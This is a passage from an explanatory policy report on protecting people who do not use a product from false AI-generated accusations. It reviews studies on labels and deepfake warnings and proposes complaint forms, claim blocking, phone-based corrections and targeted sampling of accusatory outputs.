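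Readers can believe a label saying that AI wrote a text and still find the text just as persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. Of those told that an AI had written it, 94.6% believed the label. The arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference to this increase, to how accurate people thought the message was or to whether they would share it. However, the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the arguments, so readers had less reason to reject them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made policy articles seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects.

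Experiments on false accusations are more relevant to non-users. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a video of a fictional official admitting that he had taken a bribe. The video was either a real recording of an actor or a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. The table shows how many participants in the second experiment judged him guilty because of the video.

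| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Deepfake videos exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| This video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

In a comparison group that could not hear the confession, the figure was 10.4%. The warnings helped, but nearly half of the people warned that the video was fake still relied on it. In the first experiment, even 28 of the 52 people who accepted that it was fake did so. The groups in the table had only 34 to 40 people each, and because the official was fictional, some participants may have treated the video as part of the story. A video is also more vivid than a line of text.

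*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a false summary about a non-user. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, a fake witness in a video accused a politician of a hit-and-run. The politician did not appear in the video. A warning lowered ratings of his guilt, but they stayed higher than among people who had not seen the video.

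A developer can't normally warn that a particular summary is false, which was the most effective kind of warning in these experiments, because it would withhold a summary it knew was false. It has to use a general warning that the AI can make mistakes, and this kind seems weaker for text. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared a simple disclaimer with other ways to reduce the influence of misleading AI text. According to the later deepfake paper, a warning that AI can make errors did not reduce that influence on its own. Rewording the disclaimer may not help much. In three experiments on AI-written scientific text, *Always Check Important Information!* found that the type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived the text.

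Labels can also have side effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labelling AI-generated images made people more sceptical of true claims shown with those images, and more willing to believe false claims shown with human-made ones.

A warning helps the person in the article only to the extent that readers heed it. If 1,000 people saw a false accusation with a warning that reduced belief as much as the general warning in the table, about 625 of them would still believe the accusation. A warning is worth including because it takes little effort to add, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard against a serious harm.

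### A complaint form for people without the product

Apple's phones have a "Report a Concern" button for AI features. Apple says that people can use it only while viewing the response, and that its support staff cannot see the response or the report. Someone who learns from a neighbour that an alert called her a thief would have to borrow the neighbour's phone while the alert was still there to report it.

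A complaint route for non-users should be a public web page that does not require an account. It could have fields for who the output was about, what it claimed and how the person heard about it, with an optional screenshot. People should not need to know the law to use it, since the developer's own staff can decide which rules apply. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experimental form for reporting illegal content, modelled on Facebook's, in which people had to deal with German legal provisions. The researchers deliberately made the form's AI help recommend the wrong provision in some cases.

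The main cost is the staff who compare each disputed summary with its source.

### Why deleting an output does not remove the error

Deleting a false statement from a newspaper's website removes it from that site, but deleting a language model's false answer doesn't stop the model from making the same claim again. The model generates each answer afresh from probabilities it learned in training, and often from a source text too, so deleting an answer changes neither the model nor the source. If 2% of the model's answers about a man contain a false accusation, 2% of its new answers will still contain it after the developer deletes one.

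Repeating the query once and getting a clean answer proves very little. If 2% of answers still had the problem, 50 answers in a row would be clean about 36% of the time. The developer would need about 150 clean answers in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen below 2%.

The developer should block the claim in any wording, not just one sentence. For example, after the false report that the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was a sex offender, a checker could look for any statement linking him to a sexual offence, including "he is on the registry". Staff could test the block with many queries, such as "Ashley MacIsaac criminal record" and "is MacIsaac safe to book?", in several languages and with his name misspelled.

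Blocking a claim about a named person can also hide the truth. The block may affect someone else with the same name, or a dishonest person may use a complaint to conceal a real conviction. The developer can reduce this risk by allowing the claim when a reliable source directly supports it and refers to the right person, and by reviewing each block after a fixed period. The developer should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, because retraining can bring back an old error.

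### Correcting what readers have already seen

A block prevents new copies of a false claim but doesn't change the minds of people who already believe it. Corrections can work well for claims about individuals. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, had people read 27 statements about a fictional man called John, including, in one experiment, that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. After a later statement withdrew the accusation, it had no lasting effect on what people thought of him in two of three experiments, but it did in the third.

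Those corrections came a few statements after the accusation, whereas a real one might arrive days later. They also concerned an unknown man. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to a politician's reputation. In the 2025 experiment on misleading AI text by Spearing, Gile and colleagues, however, a warning about AI errors made a later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the text's influence. The general disclaimer may therefore be most useful to a non-user if a correction follows it.

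To send a correction, the developer needs a way to reach the people who saw the error. Each phone could keep its own record of recent alerts and summaries for a few weeks. The developer would send every phone the faulty alert's identifying code, and only phones that had displayed the false summary would show the correction. The record would not have to leave the phone, and people who had missed the accusation would not learn of it from the correction. The message should state what is true, such as "A court has issued a warrant for Cole, but police have not arrested her", and the phone must not summarise it.

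### Sampling the outputs that accuse people

The developer also has to look for errors that nobody reports. Random checks are slow. In the worked example, testers needed to check about 150,000 summaries for a 95% chance of finding one that was false and adverse. If they sampled only from the 40,000 summaries that contain an adverse claim about a named person, checking 30 would be enough, because one in ten of those 40,000 is false.

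Checking a few hundred of the outputs that the software classified as adverse would give a useful estimate of the error rate. For each one, the testers should record whether the source supports the claim, how badly the claim could hurt the person and whether that person is a public figure. They should also check some outputs that the software did not classify as adverse, to find out what it misses.

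Testers can do this with public news alerts without invading anyone's privacy. For private messages, the developer could write realistic test messages, as AI Forensics did, or ask volunteers to share examples, although the volunteers' friends have not agreed to that.
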